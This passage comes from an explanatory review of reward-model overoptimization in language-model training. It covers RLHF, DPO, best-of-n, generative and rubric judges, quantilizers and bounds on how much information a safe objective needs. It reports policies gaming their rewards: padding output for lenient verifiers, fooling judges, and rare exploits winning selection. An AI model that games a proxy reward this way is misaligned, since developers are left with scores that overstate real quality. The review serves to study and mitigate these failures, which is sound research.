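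The reinforcement learning formula also has the problem that α depends on the unit of KL divergence. Since log 1 is zero, α is the gold score at d = 1, and changing the unit moves that point. Converting from nats to bits leaves the curve unchanged, but the new α is 0.83 times the old α plus 0.15 times the old β. If β measures extremal failure, then some of it has moved into α only because the unit changed. The best-of-n formula avoids this problem because a change of unit rescales its two coefficients separately. To identify the cause of a decline, researchers would need to compare the high-scoring answers with the reward model's training data.

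### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. The total is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

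Retraining therefore adds βd log k. It also moves the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. The formula can't hold for large k, since it would mean that splitting training into ever smaller rounds brings unlimited improvement. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, much smaller proxy reward models and a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the average gold score fell severely beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and went below zero. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

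The best procedure restarted from the original policy in every round and trained the reward model on all the preferences collected so far. Continuing from the latest policy, as the formula assumes, worked worst, because policies that overoptimized early often failed to recover. But this is not a clean test of the formula, because the formula also assumes short rounds, and each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds lasted 6,000 training steps, long enough for a policy to go well past the peak. The proxies also came closer to the gold model from round to round, so α and β probably didn't stay constant.

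Most of their curves average eight training runs, grouped by KL. A steep but continuous average could therefore hide sudden collapses that happened at different points in different runs.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods don't use a separate reward model. They take the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solve it for the reward. This gives each answer an implicit score equal to the penalty coefficient times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training adjusts the policy so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones.

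Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found plenty of overoptimization even with methods in which the policy never searches for answers that a reward model overrates. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs did best after the first quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no overoptimization under IPO.

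Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula from 2022 to these curves, with win rates in place of gold scores. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a smooth hump but don't establish which formula is right. *RePO* (2025) applied the logarithmic formula to a method that doesn't use a starting policy as a reference. It replaced d with the average difference in implicit score between preferred and rejected answers. Because the formula works on such different axes, it is probably just a convenient description of a hump.

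Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second answers, with opposite results. DPO then only requires those two answers to have equal implicit scores. A policy that splits its probability between them meets this requirement, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which nobody rated. In a small simulated task, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

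Later methods reduce overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that most earlier methods, including some designed to prevent overoptimization, still showed it when the KL penalty was weak. Its own method showed no decline in performance and kept the policy much closer to its starting point. The paper compares the effect to early stopping.

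### Newer models and judges that write their verdicts

Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 samples for each of 128 test prompts. Their formula for how the peak gold score changes with the amount of preference data fitted well, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. The formula doesn't describe the decline past the peak, so the result supports only part of the 2022 curve.

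Many developers now use generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that these reward models preferred, and used a separate 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. They rated successive versions of each trained model on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

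In one run, the policy and its judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. At those ratings, the gold judge would prefer a story from step 320 over one from step 460 about 85 percent of the time. Meanwhile, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972. About a quarter of the drop in the gold rating came in the last ten of those 140 steps, when it fell from 577 to 501.

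Other runs hardly declined. Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on a fixed test set but usually trained better policies. Those policies lost an average of 60 points from their peak to the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the KL penalty fiftyfold with one non-reasoning judge, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, so the runs that hardly declined probably ended before overoptimization became serious. They don't offer a fit against KL as evidence, because they couldn't fully reconstruct how earlier processing had altered their KL records.

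A rising gold rating doesn't guarantee better stories, because the gold judge is itself a model. In one run with a non-reasoning judge, 94 percent of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues had another large model compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the story from training with a non-reasoning judge in only 42 of 80 cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, describes a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to fool the gold judge too. The measured curve would then keep rising after real quality had stopped improving.

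Training with rubrics, or lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one, can fail in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the training judge's decisions with those of a panel of three leading models. Stronger training judges made fewer exploitable mistakes. But when the rubric left out important failings, judges preferred the trained model if they used the rubric and the original if they didn't. *Checking the Checkers* reports that under a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. This share showed no such trend under a strong judge, yet judges without the rubric still preferred the original model on 78 percent of prompts.

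### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward correct answers directly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that, after an early phase of training, the share of 1,000 held-out problems that models solved followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computing power, and leveled off without falling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-shaped curve and a straight line both fitted such data, with an average R² above 0.99. The fits predicted mathematics results well at up to twice the computing power used in the fitted data, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

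These curves measure correct answers, which training also rewarded, so they can't show damage to anything else the developer cares about. For example, if a model learned to write correct code that nobody else could maintain, the curves would show only improvement.

The results change when the checker makes mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code, with language models judging the programs in place of unit tests. The researchers still ran the tests to measure whether the programs worked. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the test score peaked early at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the test score peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869. When the model was trained on the real tests, the score peaked at 0.900 and finished at 0.884. The stronger judge avoided nearly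 all of the decline, although the experiment included only one run per judge.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan, 2026) trained policies on deliberately worsened verifiers, using tasks where the true reward could be computed exactly. With a verifier that was too lenient, the policy learned to pad its output. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while true performance fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 test episodes. These two measurements of true performance can't show whether the decline was gradual or sudden.

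*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) used best-of-n to choose programs and found a drop in gold score that may be steeper than the 2022 formula predicts. When the verifier ran each program, the gold score rose steadily to 0.831 at n = 2,048. With a learned verifier, it peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.104 by n = 2,048. In a related test, a learned verifier's top choice from 512 programs initially had a gold score of 0.154. If that is about the height of the peak, the gold score fell by a third between n = 512 and n = 2,048. The best-of-n formula predicts a loss of about 2 percent of the gain over that range, where d grows by only 12 percent.

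## Selection that reaches cases the measure was never accurate on

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in their curves mostly to extremal Goodhart. This happens when selection moves from the typical cases a proxy was fitted to into unusual cases where the fit may not hold.

### When longer answers stop being better

Suppose that a reward model's training data contain answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and that the true quality of an answer is 10x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words. The three lengths have qualities of 9, 16 and 21. The best-fitting straight line is 3.3 + 6x. At these lengths it is off by at most 0.7, and it explains 99 percent of the variation in quality.

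A policy that optimizes this line will write longer and longer answers. The line gives 33 points to a 500-word answer and 63 to a 1,000-word answer. True quality peaks at 25 points at 500 words and falls to 0 at 1,000. The error grows roughly as the square of the length, with no jump at 300 words, where the data end.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, and it predicts a bend. The training data suggest where the bend will come, because quality rises by 7 from 100 to 200 words but only by 5 from 200 to 300. Continuing that pattern gives gains of 3 and 1 and then a loss of 1, which correctly puts the peak at 500 words. But the difference between 7 and 5 is easy to miss when ratings are noisy.

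Real reward models do favor length. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies, from the first uses of human feedback on language models up to 2026, in which reward models favored longer answers regardless of content. But a straight line probably overstates the problem. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) estimated that the part of the reward due to length alone rose almost linearly for short answers, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones.

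Length can also mislead for a different reason, called causal Goodhart. If long answers were better only because well-informed writers had more to say, padding an answer would not improve it, and length would mislead from the first extra word.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other version of extremal Goodhart is a change of regime, in which the proxy is accurate up to some boundary and a different relationship holds beyond it. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so even careful measurements within that layer can't be extrapolated beyond it. Similarly, suppose an app cuts off answers after 500 words and the conclusion comes last. Quality then drops suddenly when an answer passes 500 words, and no one could predict the drop from data on answers of up to 300 words.

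A change of regime should therefore cause a break in the relationship between proxy and goal. The average value of the goal may also drop suddenly, depending on how the developer applies pressure. If the developer sets a fixed length for all answers and raises it from 490 to 510 words, every answer loses its conclusion at once. With best-of-n, the average would decline smoothly instead, as explained earlier.

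The loss at the break in Manheim and Garrabrant's formula can also be temporary, because the goal rises one for one with the proxy on both sides of the boundary. If the goal drops by 3 at the boundary, another 3 points of proxy score make up for it. Optimization keeps doing harm only if the goal falls as the proxy rises beyond the boundary.

### A rare exploit under best-of-n

Suppose that the starting policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 outputs, and that the exploit always gets the highest proxy score. A reward model trained on 10,000 of the policy's outputs would have seen it about once, and with a probability of 37 percent not at all. Best-of-n selects the exploit whenever at least one of the n draws contains it, which has probability

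1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

Suppose also that the proxy ranks all other outputs perfectly by goal value, that those values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the exploit has a goal value of −5.

| n | Share of winners that are exploits | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −1.7 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | −5.0 |

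The average goal value peaks at about 2.7 near n = 400. It never jumps, but someone who stops at n = 100 sees almost nothing wrong. If they read 20 of the winning outputs, there is an 82 percent chance that none is an exploit. At n = 10,000, about 13 of the 20 would be exploits.

Developers can see the problem coming if they count exploits instead of watching the average goal. As long as exploits are rare among the winners, their share grows in proportion to n, so a developer who finds 0.1 percent at n = 10 and 1 percent at n = 100 can expect about 10 percent at n = 1,000. But finding 0.1 percent takes thousands of winning outputs and someone who recognizes the exploit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about deployment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where a behavior too rare to appear in a small test can still appear among billions of queries. They estimate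 these small probabilities directly and extrapolate from them.

Where the peak falls depends on how bad the exploit is as well as how rare it is. If its goal value were −1,000 instead of −5, the average goal would peak at n = 6, where only one winner in about 1,700 is an exploit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found similarly low optima when an imperfect verifier checked real models' solutions. When accepting a wrong solution did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, even if computing power was free. The models solved the easy tasks in a few attempts, and on the hard ones further attempts were more likely to produce wrong solutions that passed.

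Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the "hacking threshold". Their theorem implies that if the goal changes direction only once as outputs rise in the proxy's ranking, the average goal under best-of-n has at most one turning point. The exploit example meets this condition, since the goal rises with rank up to the top 0.01 percent and then drops. Although that drop is abrupt, the average goal rises and then falls smoothly as n increases.

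This hump is much steeper than the ones Gao and colleagues measured. The exploit's share of winners goes from 10 to 90 percent between n = 1,050 and n = 23,000, or only about 3 nats. One possible reason theirs were more gradual is that they averaged over many prompts. If the exploit has a probability of 1 in 100 on a third of the prompts, 1 in 10,000 on another third and 1 in a million on the rest, its share rises steeply in each third but at different values of n. The average share therefore rises gradually, from about 21 percent at n = 100 to 55 percent at n = 10,000 and 88 percent at n = 1,000,000.

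### Evidence that untypical answers cause the decline

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested whether atypical answers cause accuracy to fall under best-of-n, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on problems with known answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

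They then trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K problems. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted its prediction error from each answer's reward. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty removed about half of the decline.

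This supports the extremal explanation but isn't conclusive. When Yu and colleagues ignored the reward and chose the most typical answer, they scored 80.3 percent on GSM8K at n = 512 and 22.1 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, both better than the reward model's peak. Typical answers were apparently more likely to be right, so penalizing atypical ones could have helped even if the reward model had been equally unreliable everywhere.

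### Goals that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a proxy that accurately measures some parts of a goal and omits the rest. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so the goal is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four values add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality.

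Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no value can go below zero.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system loses a little diversity and well-being but gains a lot of revenue and engagement, so the goal rises. Past the peak, it loses more than it gains. The goal falls by almost 1.9 points over the last 0.14 points of proxy score, so it seems to drop suddenly at the right end when plotted against the proxy, although the curve has no break.

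Here the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that in other cases the loss has no limit. Their main condition is that, for any level of the goal, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The other condition is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If both hold, optimizing the proxy will eventually push the goal below any given level, regardless of which attributes the proxy counts or which algorithm optimizes it.

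The main condition holds, for instance, when the goal and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows. Suppose two attributes a and b share a budget, so that a + b = 0, and the goal is −exp(−a) − exp(−b). If the proxy includes only a, and optimization raises a from −2 to 6 in steps of 2, the goal rises from −7.5 to −2, then falls to −7.5, −55 and −403.

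The model can't produce a jump, because in it the optimizer changes the world continuously and the goal depends continuously on the state of the world. The theorem also doesn't establish when the decline starts. If the recommendation system had started with all four values at 5, optimizing the proxy would have done harm from the first step.

A gradual decline leaves people time to change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this is enough if the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy. At each revision, the proxy should count the attributes that people currently value most per unit of resources. The outcome then keeps improving until those attributes are worth no more per unit than the next one. If the optimizer may waste resources, switching it off at once is the only choice that is safe in the worst case.

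Adding a missing attribute to the measure helps less if others are still missing. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a reward model for one bias, such as length, can redirect optimization to its other biases. One of these may be a preference for answers that agree with the user.

### Mild selection from a trusted distribution

If selecting too strongly causes harm, one remedy is to select less strongly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a way to do this with a guarantee, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random.

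A quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, which multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that no action's probability can grow by more than this. If the hidden harm of an action is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Because this limit is proportional to 1/q, it grows smoothly as q shrinks, from 10 times the trusted distribution's expected harm at q = 0.1 to 100 times at q = 0.01.

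Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, and a comment in *explained simply quantilizers* describes it as simpler and almost as good. Its density for an output at percentile u is n·u^(n−1), which is never more than n, so no output's probability can grow more than n-fold. For the exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 picks it 1 percent of the time, and one with q = 1/1,000 picks it 10 percent of the time. At q = 1/10,000 the quantilizer always picks the exploit, and the share stays at 100 percent as q shrinks further. The quantilizer's curve therefore flattens abruptly at that point, while the best-of-n curve levels off smoothly.

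Taylor also proved that no better guarantee is possible for someone who knows only that the trusted distribution has a low expected cost. If a strategy multiplies any action's probability by more than 1/q, that action might account for all of the hidden cost.

The guarantee for quantilizing assumes that the proxy errs mainly by overrating actions. Carey showed that if the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, quantilizing has no guarantee. If it can underrate them without limit but overrate them only by a bounded amount, either plain imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

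The most important assumption is that disasters are rare in the trusted distribution. Suppose the proxy is trading profit and 1 in 1,000 human trading strategies is reckless, making a fortune but risking a market crash. If the reckless strategies rank at the top, they make up 10 percent of what a quantilizer picks at q = 0.01 and everything it picks at q = 0.001. If 1 in 50 strategies were reckless, they could fill the whole top 1 percent, and limiting expected harm to 100 times that of the trusted distribution would be worthless. The forum post *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption by arguing that teachers may forget to penalize some failures but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves. That seems optimistic, since people can have bad habits without knowing it.

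Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from. They also warn that lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". Sudden failure is compatible with a smooth limit, because the limit applies to the expected cost. A 1 percent chance of crashing the market changes the expected cost only slightly, but the crash itself is sudden. A quantilizer that takes this chance independently 100 times has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one crash. Taylor herself found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

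Carey tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the fully optimized version leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better on the true reward than full optimization in all three tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including the pinball game, which was the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

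### Whether noise matters first and unfamiliar cases later

Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional failure to appear under mild selection and extremal failure only under strong selection. This makes sense because noise affects even a choice between two options, while a region that the starting policy visits once in 10,000 outputs hardly matters until n is in the hundreds.

The measured curves fit this order if one accepts Gao and colleagues' reading of their coefficients. Suppose the proxy score is 1.2d and the gold score is d(1 − 0.2d). They would attribute a loss of 0.2d to regressional Goodhart and 0.2d² to extremal Goodhart. The extremal loss overtakes the regressional loss at d = 1, or about 6 samples, well before the gold score peaks at d = 2.5. Both losses are present from the start, so extremal failure comes to dominate without a threshold.

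The order can vary, though, depending on how rare and how harmful the unfamiliar cases are. If the starting policy used an exploit in one of every ten outputs, best-of-10 would already select it 65 percent of the time. Noise can also do the most damage under strong selection, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed for heavy-tailed errors.

Mild selection can also succeed where strong selection fails even when no answer falls in an unfamiliar region. Yano and colleagues described such a crossover, in which wrong answers are selected at large n because their scores vary more. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and a the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. With two samples, best-of-n is right with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)a, which exceeds p exactly when a is more than one half. So accuracy in pairwise comparisons, which reward models are trained for, determines whether the second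 sample helps.

Their data covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. A reward model with this pattern does well in pairwise tests but can still pick wrong answers when n is large. A decline that appears only under strong selection therefore does not by itself show that the reward model failed on unfamiliar cases.

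## How the amount of feedback limits safe optimization

A reward model learns about the goal from feedback, so more feedback should let a developer optimize harder before doing harm. Gao and colleagues saw such a trend only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models barely beat chance, and they found no simple formula for it. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. The best achievable gain in gold reward then grows roughly as

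√min(log M, K).

### Why both data and KL limit the gain

Their model starts with a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random subset of the answers admissible, with each answer included with probability p. The starting policy has no information about rewards, so it does no better than an average answer. People compare M pairs of answers, which are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the upcoming prompt. The new policy then uses the comparison results and the prompt to pick an admissible answer.

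The KL budget limits the gain because very good answers are rare. Answers x standard deviations above average are roughly exp(x²/2) times as rare as typical ones, so shifting the policy to them requires about x²/2 nats. A budget of K nats therefore allows a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations, the limit mentioned earlier. Aouad and colleagues prove this limit for every policy using a general inequality, in which the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. With σ = 1 and K = 8, setting t = 4 gives a bound of 2 + 2 = 4, which equals √(2 × 8).

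The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of those others stays at the average. The policy can do no better than pick the best answer that is both compared and admissible. On average there are at most 2pM of these, and the highest of N normal draws averages at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Combining the two limits gives

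gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

This holds even if the labels are noisy, and however the developer uses them.

### A kink that moves slowly

For a fixed amount of data, the bound rises as √K until K is about log M, then stays flat. This kink moves very little as the amount of data grows.

| Comparisons M | Kink at K = log M | Largest gain, in standard deviations | Best-of-n samples that use this much KL |
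|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 3.7 | 2,700 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 4.3 | 27,000 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 nats | 4.8 | 270,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 5.3 | 2,700,000 |

Multiplying the data by ten adds only 2.3 nats to the useful KL budget. In best-of-n sampling, that still allows ten times as many samples, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, where KL divergence can grow as the square of the number of training steps, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would justify only 12 percent more steps.

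The theory gives only a range for where the kink occurs. To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons to rank about √(2M) answers completely. This construction reaches its limit at K = log(p√(2M)), or about half of log M. The upper and lower bounds on the gain then differ only by a factor of about √2. But with 10,000 comparisons and p = 1, the kink could be anywhere from 5 to 10 nats, or about 400 to 54,000 samples for best-of-n. A smaller p would move the kink lower, and nobody has measured p for a real system.

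The best achievable gain probably has no kink either, and the formula has one only because it simplifies the curve. For an optimal policy, each extra nat of budget adds 1/λ to the expected reward, where λ is the inverse temperature. As the policy concentrates on its top answer, λ grows without limit, so 1/λ falls smoothly to zero.

At K = log M, further optimization stops helping, but the theorem doesn't imply that it starts to hurt. A policy with more budget than it needs can leave the rest unused. In the proof, the proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Average proxy reward therefore equals average gold reward under every policy, and optimizing harder never does harm. Gold reward declines only if the proxy overrates some answers, as in the crossover that Yano and colleagues described.

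### What the experiment tested

In their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. They then fitted these peaks with a constant plus a multiple of √log M. The formula fitted well for every proxy size. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a fit with √M and 0.571 for one with M.

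So the gain clearly grows very slowly with data. The square root is less certain, because log M alone gave 0.990 for the same proxy and fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. When the labels were exact, √log M fitted better for the larger proxies. The two forms are hard to tell apart because a graph of √log M against log M is nearly straight over this range of M, departing from a line by only about 4 percent of its height.

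The fits describe the height of the peak, not the pressure at which it occurs, so they don't test for the kink directly. But they are evidence against a kink at exactly log M. Best-of-8,192 uses 8.0 nats, the logarithm of about 3,000. If the kink were at log M, the KL limit would have taken over at about 3,000 comparisons, and more data would have brought no further gain. The gain instead kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. Either the kink comes at a lower pressure than log M, or more data help in a way the model leaves out.

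The model probably leaves something out. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, then tested on new prompts whose answers nobody had compared. If rewards were really independent, the comparisons would give no information about those answers and the gain would be zero. There was a gain, so the proxies must have generalized from the answers that had been compared. The experiment therefore supports the formula more strongly than the explanation for it.

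A result with noisy labels is another reason not to use log M as a stopping point. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the labels were noise and best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples. Sixteen samples use 1.8 nats, which equals log M when M is about six comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, and their formula still fitted the peak gain well. But their noise mostly affected pairs with similar gold rewards, where a wrong label does little damage.

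### How much a safe objective must convey

Instead of limiting optimization, a developer could try to make the proxy good enough to optimize without limit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy calculated how much information about the goal such a proxy would need in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is fixed in advance and scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

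Marklund and colleagues use two baselines to define a catastrophe. The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected result of fully optimizing a reward that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximizes the output of an untrained network, for instance, might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They expect the primordial value to be far lower than the contemporary value, and they define a catastrophe as performance below some threshold between the two.

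The information a safe proxy needs also depends on attainability. An outcome's attainability is the probability that an agent which knows the environment could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If rewards are independent across outcomes, and also independent of what is attainable, then staying above the threshold requires at least

bits ≥ D(threshold, primordial value) / highest attainability of any outcome,

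where D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). (The general theorem adds half a standard deviation to the primordial value.)

A simple case from the paper shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 90 percent of policies lead to safe outcomes, but only 1 percent of all outcomes are safe. The contemporary value is then 0.9 and the primordial value 0.01. Let the threshold be 0.8, and let each outcome have a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. This is like sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups and drawing one. The agent can bring about any outcome in that group but no others, and it chooses the one with the highest proxy reward.

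The designer doesn't know which group the draw will select, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in most groups. Without information about the goal, the top outcome in a group is safe 1 percent of the time. Raising this to 80 percent takes at least D(0.8, 0.01) = 4.6 bits per group. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the total is at least 4.6 million bits.

| Bits the proxy carries about the goal | Highest possible chance of a safe outcome |
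|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 7% |
| 1 million | 28% |
| 3 million | 60% |
| 4.6 million | 80% |

The limit changes smoothly with the amount of information. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so with 300,000 comparisons alone, the outcome would be safe at most one time in eight, far less often than if the policy were picked at random.

Optimization can do damage here because the agent starts from a good position. In the simple case above, most policies happen to lead to one of the rare safe outcomes, and an agent that picks outcomes by their proxy reward loses that advantage. Aouad and colleagues instead start from a policy that is no better than an average answer, so it has no such advantage to lose.

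Still, 4.6 million bits is only about half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is prohibitive in practice, using the example of a coding agent that runs a company's software. An outcome here is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer might have to cover millions or billions of them. The conclusion depends heavily on these rough illustrations.

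### Whether independence makes the problem too hard

The most questionable assumption is that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. For example, people can approve of a power grid that has no blackouts without considering every possible sequence of log entries.

Marklund and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to outcomes that fall into known classes, assuming that all outcomes in a class have the same reward and that rewards are independent between classes. The same bound holds, but it uses the probability that the agent can reach a class rather than a single outcome. They argue that this probability may be no higher, since similar outcomes should be about equally attainable.

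That argument works only if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, not just equally often. For example, a class might contain a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environment, the class is as hard to reach as a single outcome, and the requirement stays at 4.6 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 percent of the time, and the requirement drops to about 7 bits. A grid can avoid blackouts in many ways, and an agent that finds one way blocked can often use another. The true requirement is probably between these two figures, which differ by a factor of more than 600,000.

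The theorem also assumes that the proxy uses no information from the environment beyond what the designer conveyed. In the simple case, an agent could look up where a randomly chosen policy leads and find a safe outcome 90 percent of the time. More generally, the world already reflects what people want because they have long been shaping it.

The designer could also give feedback after the agent learns which group of outcomes is attainable. The designer would then only have to identify a safe outcome in that group, which by the same calculation could take as little as 4.6 bits instead of 4.6 million. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest continued feedback as a solution. This works only if the agent asks before it acts and people can judge the outcomes it proposes.

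In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers call it problematic to define catastrophe, as they had earlier, by what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because this relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. They now measure results on a scale from the value of not deploying the agent to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a Minecraft world of random blocks where a city used to be. This makes catastrophe a matter of degree. In their small grid example, the two values are 7.8 and 0, so a result of 3.9 is halfway to catastrophe. The change doesn't undermine the theorem, because with independent rewards any outcome chosen without regard to the goal has the same expected value.

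### Between too little pressure and too much

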